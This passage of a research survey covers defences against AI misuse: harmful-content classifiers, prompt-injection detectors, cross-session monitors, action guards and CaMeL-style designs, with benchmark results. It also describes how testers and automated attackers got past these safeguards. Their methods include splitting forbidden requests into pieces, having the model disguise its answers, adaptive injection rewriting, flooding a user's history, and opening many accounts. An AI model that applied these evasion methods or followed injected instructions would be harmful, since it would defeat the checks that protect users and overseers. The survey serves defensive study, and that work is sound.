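Some content is so dangerous that the sender's purpose hardly matters. If a miss does C times as much harm as a false block, blocking an item does less expected harm than passing it whenever p, the probability that the sender means harm, is greater than 1/(1 + C). With C = 100, the threshold is just under 1%. For detailed instructions on making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, C might be a million, and blocking would make sense even if only two in a million people who asked meant harm. A content classifier can do this because it only needs to recognise the instructions.

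Classifiers can be good at catching harmful content. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreaking methods on 417 harmful requests. Earlier studies had usually tested jailbreaks on a model alone, although companies often put filters before and after the model. In one test, a jailbreak called TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 98% of the time against an unfiltered Mistral-7B. Llama Guard missed both the request and the reply in only 8% of cases, and OpenAI's moderation service missed both in 28%. Nearly all the methods were detectable by at least one filter. However, most of the jailbreaks were designed to beat models, not filters, the models are now old, and a company that combines several filters also gets the false alarms of each.

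Even for content like this, someone has to define what counts as harmful. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer ones that settle borderline cases (more than 300 lines for harassment). With the short definitions, pairs of language models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and category. With the long ones, leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000. Agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Clearer rules can remove some of a classifier's apparent errors, those caused by vague rules, but they can't supply information about the sender that the text lacks.

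#### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters for dangerous content, trained on artificial examples that Anthropic generates from written rules about what is allowed. They mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

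That version used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past these filters. Some scattered the parts of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only to someone who had read the input. The output filter checked the answer without the input, so it could classify such an answer as harmless.

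These tricks also made the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker may therefore get past the filters and still receive a poor answer. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that lowers the model's performance less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply against the input as the model writes. They paid testers to look for a single method to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions, giving at least half the detail that an unprotected model would. The table includes two later systems that the team built to use less compute.

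| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Per attempt, testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the separate filters. But the numbers are so small that, if the two systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. The testers' working time also favours the exchange classifier. They found four methods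 that worked on all eight questions against the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

In the final system, a probe reads the protected model's activations and screens all traffic with almost no added compute. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. A small version of the p problem arises because the probe scores each reply while the model is still writing it. Two replies may start with the same harmless words although only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the probe can treat the opening as harmless and change its estimate when the harmful part appears. This works because the rest of the reply soon becomes available to the probe.

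During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% listed in the table for the separate filters.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no method that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail. If the final system had been only as strong as the separate filters, they would have found about four such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish how much stronger the system is. Experts outside the paid programme broke the two-stage version on all the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools. An exchange classifier reads only one conversation,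 so it would not connect requests split across several accounts.

### Filters for prompt injection

Prompt injection is hard for a classifier to catch because the attacker's text can be harmless in itself. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss well-developed attacks. It compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context", and recommends limiting the damage an agent can do when it is fooled.

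Tests that replay a fixed list of known attacks can miss this weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used *adaptive attacks*, which change in response to the defence. In their main method against injection filters, a language model wrote several candidate injections, the researchers ran each one against the protected agent, and another model scored the results. The first model then used the scores to revise the most promising candidates, and the process repeated.

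In tests of four filters on AgentDojo tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining filters didn't solve the problem. Other kinds of defence did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

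The automated attacker could see whether the filter had flagged each attempt and the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often could not. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who did not know whether a defence was in place. The participants got 123 injections past the filters even in the strictest setting.

Many of the successful injections did not look harmful. One presented deleting a file as a step required by company policy. Real companies have policies like that, so a filter that blocked all such text would also block many ordinary office documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

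#### Newer evidence from real web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more recent test, with 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which subjects or layouts attackers prefer. Most of the injections (32,187) come from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

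The researchers asked leading models to label the pages and also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code used to write web pages. The share of injections caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates. The last column assumes that one page in 1,000 contains an injection, or 100 in every 100,000 pages.

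| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged | False alarms in 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | about 1,350 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% | about 4,030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | about 14,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% | about 21,000 |

Even with BrowseSafe-Guard, only about 7% of the alarms would be genuine. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a closer check, but not if it stopped the agent from reading the page. BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection. When given the pages as Markdown, a simpler text format, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 or more for the leading models.

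The catch rates may be too optimistic for another reason. To find real injections, Chen and colleagues started with pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. They then had three language models vote twice each and kept pages with at least four of the six votes. An injection that none of these filters flagged could not enter the benchmark. The subtler attacks that did enter were harder to detect in some settings. Switching from HTML to Markdown lowered the share caught by about 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks such as changing an agent's preferences, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions.

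A separate filter can still help an agent that recognises attacks only when asked to look for them. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and separately asked them whether the pages contained injections. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. A detector that ran before the agent started work could have stopped many of these failures.

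They also gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection and revising it after each failure. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded 0.5% to 4.0% of the time across seven agents. The revised ones succeeded 30.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 78.8% to 95.4% against the other five. These rates measure the agents' resistance, not the detector's, but they are a further reason to distrust tests that use only fixed attacks, including real ones.

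#### A filter that knows what to look for

Filters that use ordinary program code to check each reply before the user receives it have survived a long series of adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried more than 20,000 times to make models reveal secrets hidden in their instructions, testing nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With the code filter, no secret leaked in 15,000 attempts.

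Filters are unusually well suited to keeping secrets from leaking, because the developer knows in advance exactly which secrets must not leave the system. A password should not appear in a reply, no matter who asks for it or why. But no list of forbidden words would show whether a supplier's new account number is genuine.

### When more context helps

Giving a filter more to read helps only if the extra material separates harmful cases from harmless ones. In the example with 1,000 users, those marked by the signal had a 29% chance of intending harm (8 out of 28), and the others had a 0.2% chance (2 out of 972). A signal that marked the same share of harmful and harmless users would leave everyone's chance at 1%, however much text the filter read to produce it.

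A useful signal can stop working when attackers learn about it. If the harmful users changed their behaviour so that the signal marked only 2 of them instead of 8, the cost would rise from 220 to 820. If it marked none of them but still marked 20 legitimate users, the cost would be 1,020, which is worse than passing everyone.

The exchange classifier could benefit from seeing more of the conversation, which contained the information it was missing. But even a complete transcript might not contain the newspaper article behind the hospital manager's requests, or proof that a supplier's new account number is real.

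Some missing context is easier to provide. Zhang and Jiang suggest that organisations write down which resources they own, whom they trust and what they have authorised, in a form a safety system can read. They estimate that comparing the user's goal with the agent's proposed action could raise their system's detection rate on AgentDojo from 14.8% to between 40% and 60%, but they haven't built a version to test this.

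Other context may exist in records that a filter for single exchanges never reads, such as a user's earlier sessions. Some context is outside the system, such as whether a company really hired the person who asks for help scanning its network for weaknesses.

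## Monitoring behaviour over time and at the point of action

A filter that checks one message at a time cannot connect the hospital manager's three requests, but the company that runs the assistant may have all three in its logs. A *stateful monitor* keeps information from earlier requests or sessions and evaluates it together with the latest request, so it can detect a harmful combination if it groups the right requests. A different safeguard, aimed mainly at prompt injection, checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect.

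### Judging a user's history

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) compared monitors that judge single requests with monitors that judge users. Its test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, needed questions that a leading model would refuse and that were too hard for a weak model, as DecompBench's tasks were. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions, of which 50 biology questions passed every filter.

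GPT-5 refused nearly all of these questions and answered 1.3% correctly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. The rate was 50.6% when a small model split each question into innocuous ones, asked GPT-5 those, and worked out an answer from the replies. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were probably guesses.

The researchers then tested whether classifiers could recognise the pieces. For harmless examples, they split up questions that leading models answer freely, taken from an older test on similar subjects. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so the pieces were still harder to detect.

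If a monitor reads only a user's most recent requests, an attacker can ask enough harmless questions to push the earlier ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and had a second model read them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard.

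Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests. This is probably because anyone who sends hundreds of requests will send a few that look suspicious, so a patient attacker's 30 most suspicious requests resemble an ordinary user's.

### Following a conversation as it develops

A monitor can also reread a conversation each time a new request arrives. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* tests this on DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 agent, image and question-answering tasks, each with a version split into smaller requests. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A cheap language model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delays by 50%, and it remained effective when attackers mixed in random tasks. The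 researchers conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

Whether monitoring is easy depends on how much harmless work the monitor interrupts and when it raises the alarm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested both in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, a model with public weights, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They also built 2,828 conversations from AgentDojo's prompt injections, in which the agent either obeyed or refused the injected instructions.

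They set each monitor's sensitivity so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. They marked a *harm window* in each harmful conversation, from when the agent first committed to a harmful action until it carried out the overall goal. The table shows results with Gemma as the monitor.

| What the monitor judged | Split tasks flagged | Flagged in harm window | Injections flagged | Flagged in harm window |
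|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable setting | no usable setting |
| Whole conversation, for harm in the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that looked for harmful intent caught nearly all the split tasks but detected injections barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), and even its strictest setting flagged 63% of harmless conversations there. Having it judge the agent's action instead solved this and barely reduced its performance on split tasks. A likely reason is that a planted instruction is present whether or not the agent obeys it, but the agent's action differs between the two cases.

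The window results understate how useful the flags are. Most of the split-task flags outside the window came before it, often while the agent was still preparing, and an early alarm can still prevent the harm. When the researchers inspected 21 early flags, only one came before any harmful content had appeared. However, a person who reviews an early alarm may have little evidence to act on. Choosing the settings in advance, as a company would have to, lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

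In some conversations, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful, so no harm occurred. On most models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

Rereading the whole conversation after each new message takes a lot of compute when the conversation is long. Over 70 messages of equal length, a monitor that does this processes 1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 messages, while one that reads each message once processes 70.

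### Magnet

Even a monitor that covers a whole conversation doesn't carry that history over when the user starts a new one. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps attackers, then built a detector that connects sessions.

#### The attack study

Experts divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into subtasks. The researchers gave the subtasks to nine models in three ways: all in one prompt, one per turn in a single conversation, or each to a new agent that received only the earlier outputs it needed. They ran each combination of project, model and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

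Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time on average when made in one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across sessions. The subtasks were the same each time, so this comparison avoids a problem in the coding-ticket experiments, where the direct request also revealed the purpose. Refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks when the work was spread across sessions, which suggests the models were less able to recognise the goal.

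The effect varied by model. Splitting did not meaningfully raise success against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. With only two projects and 20 runs per combination, the study is too small to rank the models.

A run could also count as a success without completing an attack. A language model scored each run against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it earned at least half the points. Two of the eight phishing points were for avoiding words such as "demo", so a run could earn them by producing nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or an email but earned each of these points in 21.7% of its runs. A run that earned both needed only two more points to reach the four required for success.

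#### The detector

Magnet uses an expert-written list of the components needed for each kind of attack. After each session, a language model marks which components the session produced. It reads only the assistant's outputs, because users can easily lie about what they want.

Suppose an expert decides that unmasking an anonymous source requires four components: who was on shift, who attended an event, who has a certain job title and who opened a leaked file. Each session gets a four-digit record, with a 1 for each component it produced and a 0 for the rest.

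| Session | What the assistant produced | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rota for the night in question | 1000 |
| Tuesday | A birthday message | 0000 |
| Wednesday | Conference expense claims | 0100 |
| Thursday | The same rota again | 1000 |
| Friday | Staff with the job title | 0010 |
| Combined | | 1110 |

Magnet joins the records with a logical OR, which puts a 1 in a position if any session has a 1 there. With a threshold of three components out of four, it would flag the manager on Friday. The OR avoids counting the rota twice, which adding the records would do, and keeps the birthday message from diluting the evidence, which would happen if the records were averaged.

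The drawback is that the combined record can only grow. Suppose an administrator's ordinary work has a 0.5% chance of producing each component in any session, independently of the others. The chance that the record contains at least three of the four components is about 0.3% after 20 sessions and 53% after 200. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions made little difference to Magnet's results, but those sessions came from general chats. People whose jobs regularly involve the components would be a harder test. Letting old entries expire would help these people, but it would also help attackers who spread their activity over a long period.

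#### How well it worked

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One, the per-session detector, judged each session alone. Another, the compression detector, adapted from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), passed the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history to a language model. *Recall* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

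| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Nearly all of Magnet's improvement over the per-session detector came from using several sessions, since the compression detector, which also uses several, did almost as well. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more of them than the compression detector. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

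Magnet did better than the compression detector when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the compression detector's fell from 59% to 43%. With 15 copies, however, the compression detector had the higher recall, at 71% compared with Magnet's 62%.

These figures apply to attacks that experts had already split into components. A library covering phishing, malware and weapons would contain nothing about unmasking a hospital employee, so Magnet would miss the manager unless someone had thought to add that case.

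### Rare attackers among many users

Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on precision, which varies with how common attacks are, and attacks are far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. If half of Magnet's scenarios were attacks, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, on a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and flag about 35,700 other people, so about one flag in 500 would be correct. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 75 attackers, it could flag only 75 harmless users.

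The per-session detector would do only slightly better by this measure, catching about 45 attackers and flagging some 17,600 other people, so about one flag in 400 would be correct. Both estimates may be too pessimistic, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary use. Even so, a company could not reasonably ban users on such evidence alone, though it might use the flags to choose accounts for a more expensive check.

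*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests how detection changes as attacks become rarer. Its monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and sends a group to a language model only when enough suspicion has built up. This added little delay for about 99% of traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while flagging 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, and both flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

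### Attackers with several accounts

Magnet links sessions by user ID, so an attacker can defeat it by opening more accounts. A monitor that groups requests by similarity can sometimes reconnect the attacker's sessions. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the pieces of a cyberattack often resembled one another even when they came from separate accounts. Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter the pieces across groups, and the researchers revised the design in response.

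Similarity alone also doesn't reliably identify requests that share a purpose. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which have little in common except the project. They trained a small search model to find requests that serve the same hidden goal, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

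Better search cannot link accounts when the connection between them exists only outside the service. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) by comparing two cases. Three accounts that each request part of a project belong to one attacker in the first case, and to three strangers who never share the answers in the second. If the requests, timing and account details are the same, every monitor must treat both cases alike.

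In their experiments, they split 91 harmful programming tasks into 365 requests and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. Suppose each of the 365 requests has one harmless counterpart that a monitor can't distinguish from it. To stop every task, the monitor has to block at least one request from each, so it also blocks at least 91 of the 365 harmless counterparts, or 24.9%. If it may block only 1% of the counterparts, it can stop about 4% of the tasks.

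Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor with a perfect record of which functions each account had obtained. It stopped no attacks when every request came from a new account. Pooling all accounts stopped every attack but blocked about 22% of harmless requests for the same functions. On new kinds of task, every monitor that stayed within limits on false blocks let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt when harmless lookalikes were plentiful. When lookalikes were scarce, one monitor let through 39.8% of attacks on the first attempt, but 84.2% succeeded within five attempts.

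The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers kept only those in which every piece had at least ten harmless counterparts. They also let attackers freely open accounts that could not be linked to each other. Real accounts leave traces, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic used to link distillers. New accounts can also stand out. When harmless users had long-standing, recognisable accounts and attackers had new ones, blocking new accounts stopped every first attempt and also blocked 0.8% of harmless requests. But 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

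When an attacker sends each piece to a different provider, no single company has a record of all the pieces. Providers could pool their records, but this would considerably reduce privacy.

### The cost of long records

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A longer record lets the monitor connect more interactions, but it also exposes more about ordinary users. People ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and arguments with their employers, and the monitor has to process all of this to find a few attackers.

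Magnet's records take up little space, and a company could in principle keep them and delete the conversations. That would limit what a thief or a curious employee could read. But a note that someone has obtained three of the four parts of a phishing kit is sensitive too, and without the conversations neither the user nor a reviewer could check whether the note was accurate.

Making accounts harder to replace has a similar drawback. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, like those that banks use. These would hinder attackers with many accounts, but also people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

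### Checking an action before it happens

Prompt injection leaves less to find in a user's history, because the user has done nothing wrong. The harm comes from an action the agent is about to take, and a program placed between the agent and its tools can block that action. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the user's task and the organisation's policy justify the action's effect. Content the agent has read may suggest an action but cannot authorise it. For example, a web page's description of an outside address as an "audit" service does not entitle the agent to send reports there.

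AIRGuard translates each tool call into a standard description of the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then compares this with a record of what the user or policy has authorised, for which targets and for how long. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one cannot permit an unauthorised action. AIRGuard then allows, inspects, isolates or blocks the action, or asks the user. A log of earlier actions lets it catch some harmful sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

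Qin and colleagues tested it on AgentTrap, which hides attacks in skills and their supporting files, and on DTAP-150, which covers tasks in areas such as finance and law. AgentTrap has 91 malicious tasks and DTAP-150 has 100, and each also has 50 harmless ones.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard |
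|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94% | 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

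AIRGuard cut attack success in every case, but on DTAP-150 it also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 11 to 18 percentage points. If one in 100 of Sonnet's tasks were malicious, AIRGuard would cause about 300 harmless tasks to fail for each attack it prevented at the DTAP-150 rates, and about 13 at the AgentTrap rates. Losing 300 harmless tasks to prevent one attack might make sense for an agent that can move large sums of money but not for one that formats documents. With two competing guards, ARGUS and MELON, agents completed even fewer harmless tasks on DTAP-150, between 42% and 60%.

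Telling the agent to follow AIRGuard's rules was much less effective than using the full system. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the instructions lowered attack success from 22% to 17% and left harmless work unaffected, while the full system lowered it to 4%. The full system can act even when the model has been fooled, but only if it receives every action before the action runs. A tool that does extra things on its own server, or generated code that runs elsewhere, can bypass the system.

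Seventeen AgentTrap attacks succeeded against the two GPT agents despite AIRGuard, 11 of them because AIRGuard failed to recognise the risk of the decisive action. Deciding what a task justifies still requires judgement, and remains difficult when the decision is made outside the agent.

#### When the authorised task is the harm

AIRGuard treats the user's task as a source of authority, so it is poorly suited to stopping a user who wants to do harm. In the earlier patent example, the user had authorised deleting the ZIP files, which destroyed the last copy. DTAP-150 includes equal numbers of direct and indirect attacks, but the published rates combine them, so they do not show how well AIRGuard protects against each.

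*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark that draws the same distinction. It lists the changes a user has authorised in email, calendar and ticket tools, then records any others the agent makes. The researchers say it measures whether the agent exceeded its authorisation, not whether anyone came to harm. An agent would fail for adding an unrequested calendar reminder but pass if it sent a threatening email on its user's orders.

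A monitor can instead check whether the action is harmful, regardless of who requested it. The action-based monitor in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark did this and caught 94.3% of the split tasks, even though the user had asked for every step. But in those tasks the agent eventually took a harmful action itself, such as sending stolen data to an attacker. The hospital's assistant only retrieves lists, which the manager compares elsewhere, so this kind of monitor would have no harmful action to flag.

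## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

AIRGuard lets a model read anything and then checks the actions the model proposes. Another approach is to build the agent so that outside text has little or no influence over which actions it takes. This design doesn't depend on recognising attacks, because the same limits apply to every web page and email.

Web developers solved a similar problem with databases. Many websites used to build commands in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a quotation mark in the name field, the database could treat it as the end of the name and run the rest of the text as a command. This is called SQL injection, and a *parameterised query* prevents it. The program sends the database a command with a blank for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever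 the visitor typed only as a name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C doubts that developers will ever fully eliminate the problem and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a harder case than Hardy's compiler. David C recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary code, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

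The comparison is still useful for the software around the model. Like a parameterised query, an agent's plan can have blanks for outside text to fill. But a parameterised query only stops a visitor from changing the command. It doesn't check that the name they enter is true, and a plan with blanks has the same weakness.

### Two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

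Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then instructs the controller to have $VAR1 summarized. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only produce a bad summary.

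Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes assistants less pleasant to use. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into the request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model can plan this correctly without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The controller will then follow the steps the user wanted, but send the document to the attacker.

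### CaMeL

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. It would handle Bob's document roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
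2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and who may read them. CaMeL calls these labels *capabilities*.
3. The interpreter has the quarantined model extract the name and the address. Both inherit the labels of the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has labels of its own.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the policy for that tool. For example, the policy might allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

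An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the notes. If the attacker has replaced Bob's address, the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted file, but Bob's real address would come from the same file with the same label. Unless Bob is already a trusted contact, the interpreter has to block both addresses or ask the user about both.

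People asked many such questions tend to approve without reading them. CaMeL's developers list this fatigue among its limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

### The cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give its original completion rate as 67%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

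Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much CaMeL's policy checks contribute to its protection and its drawbacks. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with the checks on and off, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the run totals differ.

| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
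|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The policy checks cut completed tasks nearly in half, but only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without them, so most of the measured protection came from writing the plan before reading anything. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

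AgentDojo may understate the value of the checks, because most of its attacks have goals unrelated to the user's task. Checks on values should matter more against injections that closely resemble the task, such as one that changes the amount of a planned payment. The completion rates also have margins of error of about 19 to 27 percentage points, because they are based on only 16 tasks.

Randori keeps its checks on but allows *endorsement*. If a user asks it to send a friend $50 using the payment details on the friend's website, the privileged model can mark those details as acceptable for the payment before the agent opens the site. This is reasonable because the user has already chosen to rely on the site. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo. Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage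 over CaMeL may come from having fewer rules.

### Letting only restricted data through

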